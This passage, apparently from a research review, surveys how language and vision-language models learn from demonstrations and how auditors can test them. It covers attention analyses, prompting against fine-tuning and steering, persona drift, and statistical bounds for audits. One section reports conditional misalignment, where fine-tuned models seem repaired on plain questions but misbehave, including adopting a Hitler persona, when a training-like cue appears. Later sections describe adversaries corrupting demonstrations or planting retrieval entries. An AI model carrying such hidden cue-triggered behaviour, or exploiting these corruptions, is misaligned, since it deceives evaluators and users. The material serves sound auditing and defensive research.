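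Wang and Li locate the failure in the next step, transferring the mapping to the query. In the middle layers, the query's last token hardly attended to the demonstrations' answers or the relevant objects. It attended to them only in late layers, after the answers' own attention to those objects had faded. The same sequence appeared on 50 hand-annotated questions about more realistic images. In Gemma-3-12B, the answers' attention to the right regions peaked between layers 11 and 23, while the query's attention to the demonstrations rose sharply only from about layer 29.

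A delay is not necessarily a failure, though, because an answer token's hidden state carries information forward from layer to layer, and the query could still obtain the mapping from it after attention to the picture had faded. Correct answers also tended to come with stronger late attention to the relevant regions, which suggests that the query normally gets this information in late layers. These measurements are of image prompts, so they don't show whether text prompts avoid the delay.

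While the model is answering, the proposed remedy finds the layer where the answers' attention to their pictures is most concentrated, selects the image tokens that receive well above average attention there, and strengthens the query's attention to them in later layers. If failed transfer were the main cause of the gap of 4 to 25 percentage points and the remedy corrected it, accuracy should rise a lot. The gains ranged from 0 to 1.1 points. The three artificial tasks had 290 test queries each, so one more correct answer raises accuracy by 0.34 points. Of the 12 comparisons on these tasks, two showed no change, six showed a gain of one query, and four showed a gain of about three. These results are therefore weak evidence that failed transfer explains the gap.

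### What attention maps leave out

dos Santos and colleagues combined attention maps with changes to the demonstrations. Their seven models had 4 to 9 billion weights and wrote captions for three benchmarks, with similar pictures and their captions as demonstrations. Blacking out the demonstration pictures barely changed most models' scores. In Idefics2 and LLaVA-Next-Interleave, attention also went mostly to text, including the opening words of the prompt, and the demonstrations' captions generally received more of it than their pictures. The researchers conclude that these models learn mainly from the text of the demonstrations.

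A model can evidently attend strongly to a picture without gaining anything from its content, so attention maps alone would not have been enough. Another model, InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B, concentrated its attention on images and largely ignored the captions, yet its scores on two of the three benchmarks improved when the demonstration pictures were black. Across the models whose maps were compared, attention looked much the same with real and black pictures.

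The blackout test also has a weakness, because a model can do well by copying the caption of a similar picture, which may nearly describe the query. Baldassini and colleagues found that an earlier Idefics model wrote far worse captions when the demonstration pictures were wrong. *Unveiling Effective In-Context Configurations for Image Captioning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses attention patterns to help explain such copying. It found that attention gathers on punctuation and the markers between examples, and flows mostly within each example. These patterns give reason to suspect particular components, but an intervention is needed to show that those components cause the copying.

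dos Santos and colleagues also compared Idefics2 before and after instruction tuning, its additional training to follow instructions. The tuned version wrote better captions without demonstrations but scored about 20 points lower than the original with them. After its first layer, it paid little attention to the middle of the prompt, where the demonstrations are. This is only one pair of checkpoints, but the attention map and the scores agree, and an auditor would have reason to repeat tests of demonstrations after any such training.

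### Internal evidence in an audit

Internal measurements are most useful for deciding what to test next. If a model attends to the right objects in its demonstrations but answers the query wrongly, the auditor can state the rule in the prompt and see whether the error persists. If a new checkpoint gives "recall" more weight than the old one on the same prompts, the auditor can run more tests with altered animals. Internal traces can also reveal a conflict that doesn't show in the answer, as Jiao and colleagues found with planted rules.

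An auditor who finds nothing wrong inside a model still cannot be sure how it will behave on unseen demonstrations. The auditor derives the vectors from rules chosen in advance, but an adversary may use a rule for which no one has derived a vector. Ablation has a similar limit. It shows what a component does on the tested prompts, but other components may produce the same behaviour on different prompts.

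The tools do not transfer reliably between model families either. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reproduced its main findings with function vectors on Qwen3, but the vectors did not induce tasks on Gemma3. Wang and Li left out two open models because extracting the models' attention maps used up the memory of an 80-gigabyte processor.

Outside auditors cannot take these measurements on closed models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main model in Liu and colleagues' experiments on broad misalignment. A developer could examine its own model and publish the results, but outsiders could check those results only against the model's answers.

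## Comparisons of ways to steer a model

People without access to a model's weights can still steer it through the prompt, whereas activation steering requires access to the model's internals and fine-tuning requires at least the developer's permission. Prompting may be a weaker method, depending on how well its effect carries over to cases the prompt doesn't mention and how long it lasts. No published study appears to compare instructions, demonstrations, fine-tuning and activation steering using the same information, so the evidence comes from comparisons of two or three methods at a time.

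### The same facts in the prompt and in training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. In one dataset, sentences about certain celebrities always gave the name before the description. The test gave a description and asked the model to choose the right name from four. With the dataset in its prompt, the model was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, which is worse than guessing, because it chose names that had come after a description in training, and those belonged to other celebrities.

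Putting the data in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning for reversed comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". In a larger set of facts about 110 renamed categories of animals and objects, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because related facts supported the same answers. When the training data contained only one fact about a category, putting the data in the prompt barely helped.

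Lampinen and colleagues also removed most of the disadvantage of fine-tuning. They had a model draw inferences from the data in its prompt, then fine-tuned on the training set with these inferences added. This often worked better than putting the original data in the prompt. Fine-tuning therefore does worse partly because the training data leaves such inferences unstated.

These experiments test facts, and a demonstrated behaviour may generalise differently. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) found that earlier comparisons favoured prompting partly because they used models of different sizes. When both methods used the same models and the same number of examples, fine-tuned models also generalised well to unfamiliar data. Fine-tuning can even work better than prompting when a rule contradicts the training prior, as in the earlier experiment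 where models had to swap "Yes" and "No".

Adding demonstrations to an instruction does not reliably improve a model's answers. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), three demonstrations raised the share of acceptable answers to simple instructions in 12 of 20 models. If the demonstrations had no effect and each model's score were equally likely to rise or fall, 12 or more scores would rise about a quarter of the time.

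### Prompting against activation steering

The largest direct comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well each method gets a model to include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to ordinary requests. A language model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a fluent, relevant answer without the concept gets 0.

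The table averages the published scores over the two layers the researchers tested in each model. LoRA and LoReFT are forms of fine-tuning that need less compute than full fine-tuning. The last three methods change the model's activations. ReFT-r1 trains a direction for each concept, and difference-in-means gets one by subtracting averages, as Bigelow and colleagues did. A sparse autoencoder learns directions without labelled examples.

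| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting has the best average across the two models, but only because of its score on the larger one. On the smaller model, it ties with LoReFT. The larger model evidently follows written instructions better, whereas most other methods do little or no better on it.

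AxBench did not give the prompt and the trained methods the same information. Most of the trained methods learned from up to 144 example answers per concept, while the prompt was an instruction that another model had written from a description of the concept. Instructions won, but AxBench did not put the same example answers into the prompt as demonstrations, which could have done better or worse.

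*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders. With better selection and labelling of their directions, the autoencoders came close to LoRA. LoRA scored well below prompting in AxBench, so this narrows the gap with prompting but doesn't close it. The ranking could also differ for other behaviours. In Jiang and colleagues' image experiments, trained internal shifts slightly outperformed 32 real demonstrations.

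### Changes that nobody requested

A single score for the intended behaviour can hide changes in other behaviours. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured these side effects by asking models to rewrite texts. They scored reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length from 0 to 1, so that a requested change r and an actual change c are both lists of four numbers. From these they calculated

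- steering error = the length of r − c
- miscalibration = the part of r − c that lies along r, divided by the length of r
- side effects = the part of c at right angles to r, divided by the length of c

Suppose a user asks a model to increase difficulty by 0.4 and change nothing else, but the model increases both difficulty and formality by 0.3. The steering error is 0.32, the miscalibration is 0.25 and the side-effect score is 0.71. Llama-3.3-70B had a similar median side-effect score, 0.718, and a median steering error of 0.452. Choosing levels at random would give a steering error of 0.770.

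The model did better when a request matched the usual association between difficulty and formality in writing. Its median error was 0.404 when it had to change both in the same direction and 0.535 when it had to change them in opposite directions. An evaluator who tests only common combinations will therefore underestimate the error on unusual ones.

On Llama-3.1-8B, rewording the prompt to give more specific instructions, without a warning to change nothing else, reduced miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects remained severe. Sampling four answers and keeping the one with the lowest steering error brought this small model's median error to 0.404, better than a single answer from GPT-4.1. After that, each doubling of the number of samples lowered the error by at most 0.031.

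Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model by reinforcement learning on a simpler version of the task, with only difficulty and formality. Its mean error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, compared with 0.210 for the best of 128 samples from the model before fine-tuning. The mean side-effect score did not fall (0.147 before, 0.160 after). However, the score before fine-tuning was artificially low because the model had copied the source text unchanged in 13% of cases, and a copy has no side effects.

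In a further result, the difference in side effects between requests for matching and opposite changes shrank from 0.114 to 0.005 after training, mainly because the score for matching changes, the easier requests, worsened from 0.216 to 0.322. The score for opposite changes barely improved, from 0.330 to 0.317. The paper nevertheless takes the smaller difference as a sign that training separated difficulty from formality.

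### A new topic or a longer conversation

All of these tests measure a model's answer right after the prompt. In use, a system prompt may have to govern hundreds of later answers, on subjects its author never considered. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models playing eight fictional characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds. In half the conversations the user interviewed the character, and in the rest the user asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan.

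The models kept to their personas less and less in both kinds of conversation, and the decline was greater when the user asked for ordinary help. Their measured personality traits moved towards those of the same models without a persona. The conversations fitted within every model's context window, so the persona description was still in the context. The change of topic is a likely reason for the difference between the two kinds of conversation, though answers to practical requests may also be longer. On questions about the character's background, the decline did not differ significantly between the two.

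Fading can make a model safer. At the start of the conversations, models with personas complied with harmful requests more often than models without them. As the conversations continued, the models with personas refused more of these requests and became more like the models without them. If a system prompt instead makes a model more cautious than usual, the same fading would make it less safe.

One proposed reason that instructions weaken during a conversation is that the system prompt receives a shrinking share of attention as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes this hypothesis and an experiment in which instructions weakened significantly within eight rounds. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), that experiment used LLaMA-2-70B in conversation with itself, so it is a poor guide to how quickly instructions weaken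 when newer models talk to people.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, separated length from content by using a control. They took snapshots of real coding sessions and asked the model unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best. They then repeated the questions after meaningless filler with the same number of characters and the same division into turns. A judge scored how closely each answer matched the model's usual assistant manner, from 0 to 3, and the drift was

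Δ = average score after filler − average score after the real session

In one long session, 17 of 23 models drifted by at least 0.30. The filler was just as long, so length alone cannot explain the drift. The drift often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily. Text from an unrelated coding session caused a similar amount. An auditor could therefore find much of the drift with a short stretch of realistic work, but might miss it with long filler.

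However, Ding and colleagues measured a manner that came from training rather than from a prompt, so their result does not rule out fading attention as a reason the personas fade. Their main measure also used only five questions about coding. On the full set of 25 questions, the drift was smaller for 22 of the 23 models.

A short reminder of the assistant's identity, with one example of the desired answer format, restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested. Control messages suggested that much of this effect was a general reset that other short exchanges could also produce. Neither a reminder nor the original prompt can help if the software doesn't send it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) notes that several agent programs have lost the system-level persona prompt when resuming a session. Earlier answers in the persona's voice remain in the conversation,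 but whether the persona continues depends on what happens next.

A prompt's subject can also affect how a model interprets the wording. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that OLMo-2 models had learned to associate certain sentence patterns with certain subjects, which can lead a model to answer "France" to a question about food in Paris. A prompt that works on one subject may work partly because of such a pattern.

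No study appears to have set a behaviour with text demonstrations and then measured whether it persists when the questions are in another language or include pictures. Gulati and Raval's fine-tuned model was far more misaligned on questions with pictures than on text alone, so results from text-only tests may not hold for questions with pictures.

### Later text that contradicts the instruction

Earlier replies in a conversation can also conflict with its instructions. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) gave models an instruction, such as to answer in a particular language, and then inserted up to 50 invented replies in which the assistant did something else. They tested 13 models on 16 instructions, and each model's average rate of following them fell between 1% and 99%, with models at both extremes. Standard measures of capability barely predicted this rate, so an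 evaluator has to test this conflict directly on each model.

A single sentence of instruction can be enough to change which word a model predicts. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as if it were another, such as "letter" as if it were "mouse", and asked it to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and grey. Across 870 pairs of words, the instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word ("letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered the probability of the natural word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

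Next they inserted a sentence between the instruction and the question. "The letter eats crumbs", which agrees with the instruction, changed almost nothing. "The mouse eats crumbs" made "mouse" the more probable answer again. A sentence that used "mouse" where "letter" belongs had a similar effect. Without the instruction, such odd sentences had little influence.

A reversal is not necessarily disobedience. The instruction gives "letter" a new meaning without removing the old meaning of "mouse", so either word is a defensible completion. The ordinary sentence may just have made "mouse" more likely. The test would be clearer if the instruction also banned the natural word.

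The contrary examples may instead come from a new user, such as when several people share an assistant. Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had sixteen models continue existing dialogues and found that they matched the conversation's style strongly, often more than people do. Larger and instruction-tuned models matched it less, which fits the earlier evidence that instruction tuning can reduce reliance on demonstrations. The study did not test style matching against a standing instruction, so it does not measure how often a new user's examples override the first user's.

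Users do change their minds, so a test that counts every departure from the original prompt as a failure would penalise some correct behaviour. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) presents a benchmark, PERSIST, which first establishes facts about a user, then adds passing moods and ambiguous remarks, and finally applies pressure to abandon those facts. It counts a well-supported change as correct and a change under pressure as an error. A firm system message can help against harmful examples, as it did for Gemini.

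### Failing to infer a rule and failing to keep following it

A wrong answer late in a conversation may mean that the model stopped following the rule or never inferred it. A reminder can help only in the first case. The evaluator needs better demonstrations or a written rule in the second.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) isolates the failure to infer a rule from demonstrations. It draws two, four or eight demonstrations from one of two pools of ten, keeping the prompt template and kinds of query the same. The examples in one pool fit several rules, while those in the other point strongly to one. Accuracy was consistently higher with the pool that pointed to one rule, and the advantage generally grew with the number of demonstrations.

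To separate the two failures, an evaluator can measure how often the model follows the rule without the prompt (b), immediately after the prompt (a₀) and after t further rounds (aₜ). The share of the effect that remains is

(aₜ − b) / (a₀ − b)

If b, a₀ and aₜ are 10%, 90% and 50%, half the effect remains and the model has a problem with persistence. If a₀ is also about 10%, there was no initial effect. The model may have failed to infer the rule or failed to apply it, and stating the rule in the prompt helps to distinguish these causes, as in *TwinICL*. The baseline b must include the same later conversation as aₜ if that conversation alone could affect the behaviour.

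### Repairs that pass a plain test

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning does not need an instruction to stay in the context, but the prompt can still determine whether a trained behaviour appears. *Conditional misalignment* examines three ways to stop narrow harmful training data from causing broad misalignment: mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and adding a prompt during training that makes the harmful answers seem acceptable.

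All three usually worked on the standard questions, such as how to make money quickly. The researchers then added cues that resembled the harmful training data. The misalignment rates in the table are averages over eight questions, except the fishing figure, which comes from one.

| Model and training | Plain questions | With a cue | The cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes, the rest harmless | 0% | 8.7% | A mention of a fishing trip |
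| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, the rest harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | A request to answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | The same |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | Near 0% | 0.41% | The same |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% | A statement that the answer is for a class |

The cue could trigger misbehaviour on unrelated subjects, so a model asked to format its answer as code could express harmful views on matters other than programming. Later training on harmless examples left much less conditional misalignment than mixing did, even though all the repairs look nearly perfect on plain questions.

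The third repair is called inoculation prompting. The developer adds a system prompt during training that explains the bad behaviour, then removes it before release. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, among 3,000 harmless examples, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without inoculation, the trained models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. With it, nine of ten models almost never did when there was no system prompt, but they did so nearly 100% of the time when the training prompt returned. (All of these tests used an answer format that had marked the Hitler examples in training. Without that format, the models behaved normally.)

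The persona also returned with prompts that only resembled the original, such as "When roleplaying, be funny!", and even with an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. A cue can therefore trigger a behavior through shared words even when its meaning is the opposite. How often such prompts brought the persona back varied widely between training runs.

Some forms of training reduced the problem. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions. With the training prompt present at test time, it gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of the standard questions after training on another model's answers, compared with 11.6% after training on its own. Including written reasoning in the training data lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%, though part of that drop occurred even when the researchers removed the reasoning. All these experiments used supervised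 fine-tuning, so the rates could differ under the reinforcement learning that large developers use.

An evaluator who asks only plain questions can't find this failure by asking more of them. A thousand clean answers show that misbehaviour is rare on plain prompts, which is true of these models. If a share s of real prompts contains a cue, the rate in use is

s · (rate with the cue) + (1 − s) · (rate without it)

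If a cue appears in 2% of prompts, and a model gives misaligned answers to 20% of the prompts with the cue and none of those without it, four in every thousand answers would be misaligned. All of them would come from prompts that the test left out. Demonstrations could supply such a cue by accident. For instance, sixteen harmless coding examples make a prompt look more like a training set of insecure code.

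The evaluator therefore has to vary the system prompt, format and subject, and run the same variations on the original model to check that the cue alone does not cause the behaviour. A developer can take the variations from its own training records, including prompts it used only during training. An outside evaluator without those records has to guess, so a clean result covers only the cues it tried.

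## Turning the evidence into a specification and an audit

A specification has to define which prompts it applies to and what the model should do with them. Suppose a tool's users give a model up to sixteen animal photographs, each with a number beside it, then a new photograph without a number. The prompt contains no question, so the demonstrations alone set the task.

### Four kinds of clause

A specification for this tool could contain the following clauses, with figures that are only illustrative.

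- Rule-following: if the labels of at least three altered animals fit counting and not recall, and no label contradicts counting, the model gives the visible number for at least 90% of altered animals and 95% of ordinary ones. If those labels fit recall instead, it gives the usual number equally often.
- Invariance: changing the order of the demonstrations, the colour palette of the page or the layout of pictures and numbers changes the answer to at most 1 query in 100, beyond the changes that occur when the auditor runs an identical prompt twice.
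- Protection: no demonstrations lead the model to comply with a harmful request that it refuses without them, or to give harmful advice on another subject.
- Ambiguity: if the demonstrations fit two rules that give different numbers for the query, or if their labels conflict, the model points this out in at least 80% of cases. It does so in at most 5% of cases when the demonstrations settle the rule.

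The rule-following clause covers both rules because a model that always counts, whatever the prompt shows, would pass a test of counting alone. The clause sets separate limits for altered and ordinary animals because a pooled score could hide a loss on either kind.

In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs of demonstrations and gave each new input its correct answer. Accuracy on sentiment, logic and mathematics problems could still fall substantially, especially for smaller models and harder tasks. An auditor therefore can't rely on correct labels alone and has to compare the model's answers before and after the demonstrations change.

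The protection clause applies to every possible set of demonstrations, so testing a sample of them cannot confirm it. An auditor can test a narrower claim, for example that a search through 10,000 prompts finds no failure when an adversary may alter two of sixteen demonstrations.

The ambiguity clause needs its limit on false alarms because a model could otherwise pass it by attaching a warning to every answer. If the prompt also states the rule in words, it no longer matters whether the demonstrations fit several rules, and the model needs to warn only about demonstrations that contradict the stated rule.

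### Listing the rules that still fit

To test the ambiguity clause, an auditor has to know which rules fit a set of demonstrations. Research on programming by example offers a method. Programming-by-example systems infer a program from a few inputs and outputs, as when a spreadsheet fills a column with first names after the user types two of them. The version space is the set of candidate programs that fit the examples.

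*Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (Si and Zhang, 2026) studies adversaries who change some of the examples. Suppose the examples map "Ada Lovelace" to "Ada" and "Grace Hopper" to "Grace", so the intended rule is to return the first word. If someone changes "Grace" to "Hopper", the rules "return the first word" and "return the second word" each fit one example. A system that picks the second-word rule will return "Turing" for "Alan Turing".

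An auditor can do something similar for leg counting by writing down the answer that each candidate rule would give to each demonstration.

| Rule | Ordinary dog | Ordinary parrot | Five-legged horse | Three-legged peacock | Three-legged dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label in the prompt | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Count the visible legs | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Recall the usual number | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
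| Recall the usual number and add one | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Recall, and add one if the animal looks odd | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The first four demonstrations fit both counting and the rule about odd-looking animals, because the two altered animals each have an extra leg. Only the dog with a missing leg distinguishes the two rules.

Si and Zhang define the margin between two rules as the number of demonstrations on which they disagree. Here the margin between counting and recall is 3, but the margin between counting and the odd-animal rule is only 1. An adversary could make the odd-animal rule fit all five demonstrations by changing the last label from 3 to 5. In general, if the intended rule and a rival disagree on μ demonstrations and an adversary changes k of those labels to match the rival, the intended rule has k errors and the rival has μ − k. The rival therefore fits at least as well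 as the intended rule once k reaches half of μ.

Some prompts have no single correct interpretation. Suppose the only altered animals in a prompt are a five-legged horse labelled 5 and a three-legged peacock labelled 2. The user may have counted legs and mislabelled the peacock, or recalled the usual numbers and mislabelled the horse. The prompt is the same in both cases, so no model can be right in both. Si and Zhang show that this can happen whenever two rules disagree on at most 2k demonstrations and k labels may be wrong. To guarantee that a model can identify the intended rule despite k wrong labels, a prompt needs at least 2k + 1 demonstrations on which that rule disagrees with each rival, so three are enough when one label may be wrong.

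They also tested language models on 20 tasks in which a single example separated the intended rule from a rival. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 20 with correct examples and none with corrupted ones. When the margin is 1, an adversary can make the wrong rule fit every example. The model then has no conflict to report, so this result doesn't necessarily reveal a fault in the models. The remedy is to add more examples that separate the rules.

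The method depends on a complete list of rules. Si and Zhang used a small programming language whose programs a computer can enumerate, but nobody can enumerate the rules that a vision-language model might infer. If many of the model's wrong answers match no rule on the list, the auditor should look for missing rules.

### Running the audit

The auditor first defines the population of demonstrations: which pictures and labels it includes, how many appear in a prompt, who or what selects them, and whose message contains them. The auditor also states what an adversary knows and can change. For example, Si and Zhang assume an adversary who understands the whole system and can alter up to k examples but does not change the query.

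The next step is to sample ten context draws from this population, ideally with no demonstrations in common. If the same striking picture appears in every draw, it can affect every result and make the draws look more consistent than they should.

Each altered prompt needs a matched control that differs in only one respect. If the alteration is a wrong label, the control is the same prompt with the right label. Jiao and colleagues used 60 queries for each of their operator tasks with four demonstrations. They placed the error in each of the four positions and repeated each test with three random seeds, which gave 720 comparisons per task. An audit of leg counting should also include prompts with no demonstrations and prompts that show the photographs without their numbers. If the demonstrations contain harmful advice, another control is a prompt with the same text presented as documents.

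The auditor then varies both the number of demonstrations and the number with wrong labels. Testing one error among four, one among sixteen and four among sixteen separates the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their proportion.

A program can check leg counts by exact match, but the protection and ambiguity clauses require a judge. Liu and colleagues checked their judge against blinded human labels for a random eighth of the answers from each condition of their main experiment. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance with a maximum of 1, was 0.92 between the two annotators and 0.87 between the judge and the final human labels. An auditor needs such a sample from every kind of condition, because the same judge later missed 20 of 34 failures, all of them under attacks or instructions to continue.

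Missed failures also weaken a clean result. If the judge catches a share s of failures, the auditor has to divide the upper bound on the rate of flagged answers by s to bound the failure rate. A bound of 1% becomes 1.2% if the judge catches 85% of failures, and 2.4% if it catches 41%, as it did in that later sample.

Asking the same judge several times helps little if it repeats its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measures this repetition separately for correct and incorrect answers. Pooling the two would make an accurate judge appear to have highly correlated errors, just because it consistently accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones.

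Finally, the auditor reports the average over all draws, the result for the worst draw and the worst result found by search. A model might follow the rule 92% of the time on average, 71% in the worst draw and never with the demonstrations found by search. Chance alone will make one of ten draws look worse than the others, so the auditor should retest the worst draw on new queries before reporting it.

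### When failures come in clusters

Suppose the audit finds no failures. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is p, the probability of a clean result in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 300 trials, the bound is 1.0%. The Wald interval, which most textbooks use, would run from 0% to 0%, but 300 trials can't prove that failures are impossible. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found in simulations that the Wald interval was among the least accurate methods and that the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals did better. The formula above is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound for zero failures.

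But 300 answers from ten context draws are not independent. A draw that misleads the model on one query may well mislead it on others. The intraclass correlation ρ describes how similar the results within a draw are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different draws, and 1 if every query in a draw has the same result. With m queries per draw, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the design effect. For ten draws of 30 queries with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7, so the 300 answers count as about 31 independent ones. The approximation 3/n gives a bound near 10%, and the exact formula gives 9.2%.

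Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that putting an effective sample size into a formula for independent trials is only approximate. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each draw its own failure rate. For these ten draws, that model gives a bound of about 4.5%. The table compares the two methods for clean results with ρ = 0.3.

| Draws × queries per draw | Design effect | Effective sample | Bound from effective sample | Beta-binomial bound |
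|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 1.0 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 × 3 | 1.6 | 188 | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 30 × 10 | 3.7 | 81 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| 10 × 30 | 9.7 | 31 | 9.2% | 4.5% |
| 10 × 100 | 30.7 | 33 | 8.8% | 3.2% |

By either method, 30 draws of 10 queries give a tighter bound than 10 draws of 100, with less than a third as many answers. An auditor who can collect only a limited number of answers should therefore add more draws before adding queries to each one.

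The auditor can't estimate ρ from a result with no failures, so they have to either take the value from a similar condition in which some failures occurred or report bounds for several plausible values. A value of 0.3 is not extreme, since *Who Gets Named* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt. At that correlation, its 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones.

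Even a lower correlation can matter when many queries share a draw. In the leg-counting test by Wang and colleagues, the standard deviation of 14.6 points across draws implies a ρ of about 0.08, if each draw covered the 200 images the study lists. The design effect for 200 queries per draw is then about 17, so each draw gives only about as much information as 12 independent answers.

When an audit does find failures, the auditor can calculate a clustered standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formula

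SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different answers from the same draw, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers all such pairs, counting each pair in both orders. It is positive if answers from the same draw tend to be better or worse than average together.

Draws often share their queries as well, so one difficult picture may cause a failure in every draw. Liu and colleagues account for both kinds of dependence with a bootstrap, which resamples the questions and draws 20,000 times and measures how much the result varies.

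Even with independent trials, a clean result is weaker evidence when the failure would be rarer. Kaur compares a given failure rate with one half as high. After 520 clean trials, the evidence favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. A test large enough to detect common labelling mistakes may therefore be nearly useless for detecting a rare and dangerous failure.

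### Random samples and searching adversaries

These bounds apply only to demonstrations drawn in the same way as the auditor's. Suppose one possible prompt in ten million makes the model fail. A random sample of 300 prompts will almost certainly miss it, and the auditor will correctly conclude that random prompts rarely cause failures. But an adversary who finds that prompt can use it every time. Kaur points out that a sample with no failures from one distribution puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another unless the auditor can justify some link between them.

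Si and Zhang compared edits chosen by search with random ones. On eight hand-picked programming tasks, a single searched edit made the system return a wrong program every time. Random typos succeeded in 10.3% of trials, and random edits of similar size in 16.7%. On 141 tasks from an outside collection, searched edits succeeded on 5.7% of tasks and random typos in 1.0% of trials. Testing with random corruption therefore underestimated the system's vulnerability on both sets of tasks, although searched edits also failed on most of the outside tasks.

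A search may also fail because it is too simple. Si and Zhang allowed two edits on 60 tasks with margins of 2 or 3. A greedy search, which chose the most damaging first edit and then looked for a second, found no successful attack. An exhaustive search of the candidate edits succeeded on all 60. The greedy search missed these attacks because the first edit often looked harmless until the second was added. The range of edits also matters. In another test, they found one weakness when they tried 100 replacement outputs per example, but not when they tried 20.

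To interpret a failed search, an auditor needs to know how often the search finds a weakness that exists. Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model known to have the weakness. For leg counting, a developer could fine-tune a copy of the model to answer "6" whenever a certain picture appears among the demonstrations, then check whether the search finds this behavior.

The auditor also needs to know how often the search succeeds against acceptable models. If it succeeds against 90% of vulnerable models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed search favours "acceptable" by 9 to 1. If it instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable ones, a failed search favours "acceptable" by only 1.5 to 1. Each whole search counts as one trial, even if an expert tries a hundred prompts, because the expert bases each prompt on the result of the last.

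### What certification offers

Certification provides a proof that no alteration within stated limits can change an answer. A vote among separate groups of demonstrations can supply one. If the winning answer has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂, the winner is safe as long as no more than r votes change, where

r = (v₁ − v₂ − 1)/2, rounded down

With five groups, a unanimous vote gives r = 2, a vote of 4 to 1 gives r = 1, and a vote of 3 to 2 gives r = 0.

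The guarantee assumes that each demonstration belongs to only one group and that each group's answer depends only on its own demonstrations. The model must also give the same answer whenever it receives the same prompt.

Retrieval can undermine these assumptions. If the system fills the groups in order of similarity to the query, one planted entry shifts later demonstrations by one place and may change several groups. The developer can prevent this by assigning demonstrations to groups by their content. Even then, a planted entry may push a genuine one out of the prompt, so it can change two votes.

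A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. If every group of demonstrations contains only ordinary animals, all five votes may be "2" for a three-legged peacock. Each group therefore needs its own demonstrations that separate counting from recall. The certificate also covers only the voting system, so it doesn't show how the same model behaves with all the demonstrations in one prompt.

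In Si and Zhang's experiments, the guarantee often didn't cover even one altered example. On 79 public tasks, with three groups of one example each, the median r was 0, and an adversary who could alter two examples defeated the vote on every task. On 30 artificial tasks, the vote resisted every one-example attack they tried, but r was again 0, so a different attack might have succeeded.

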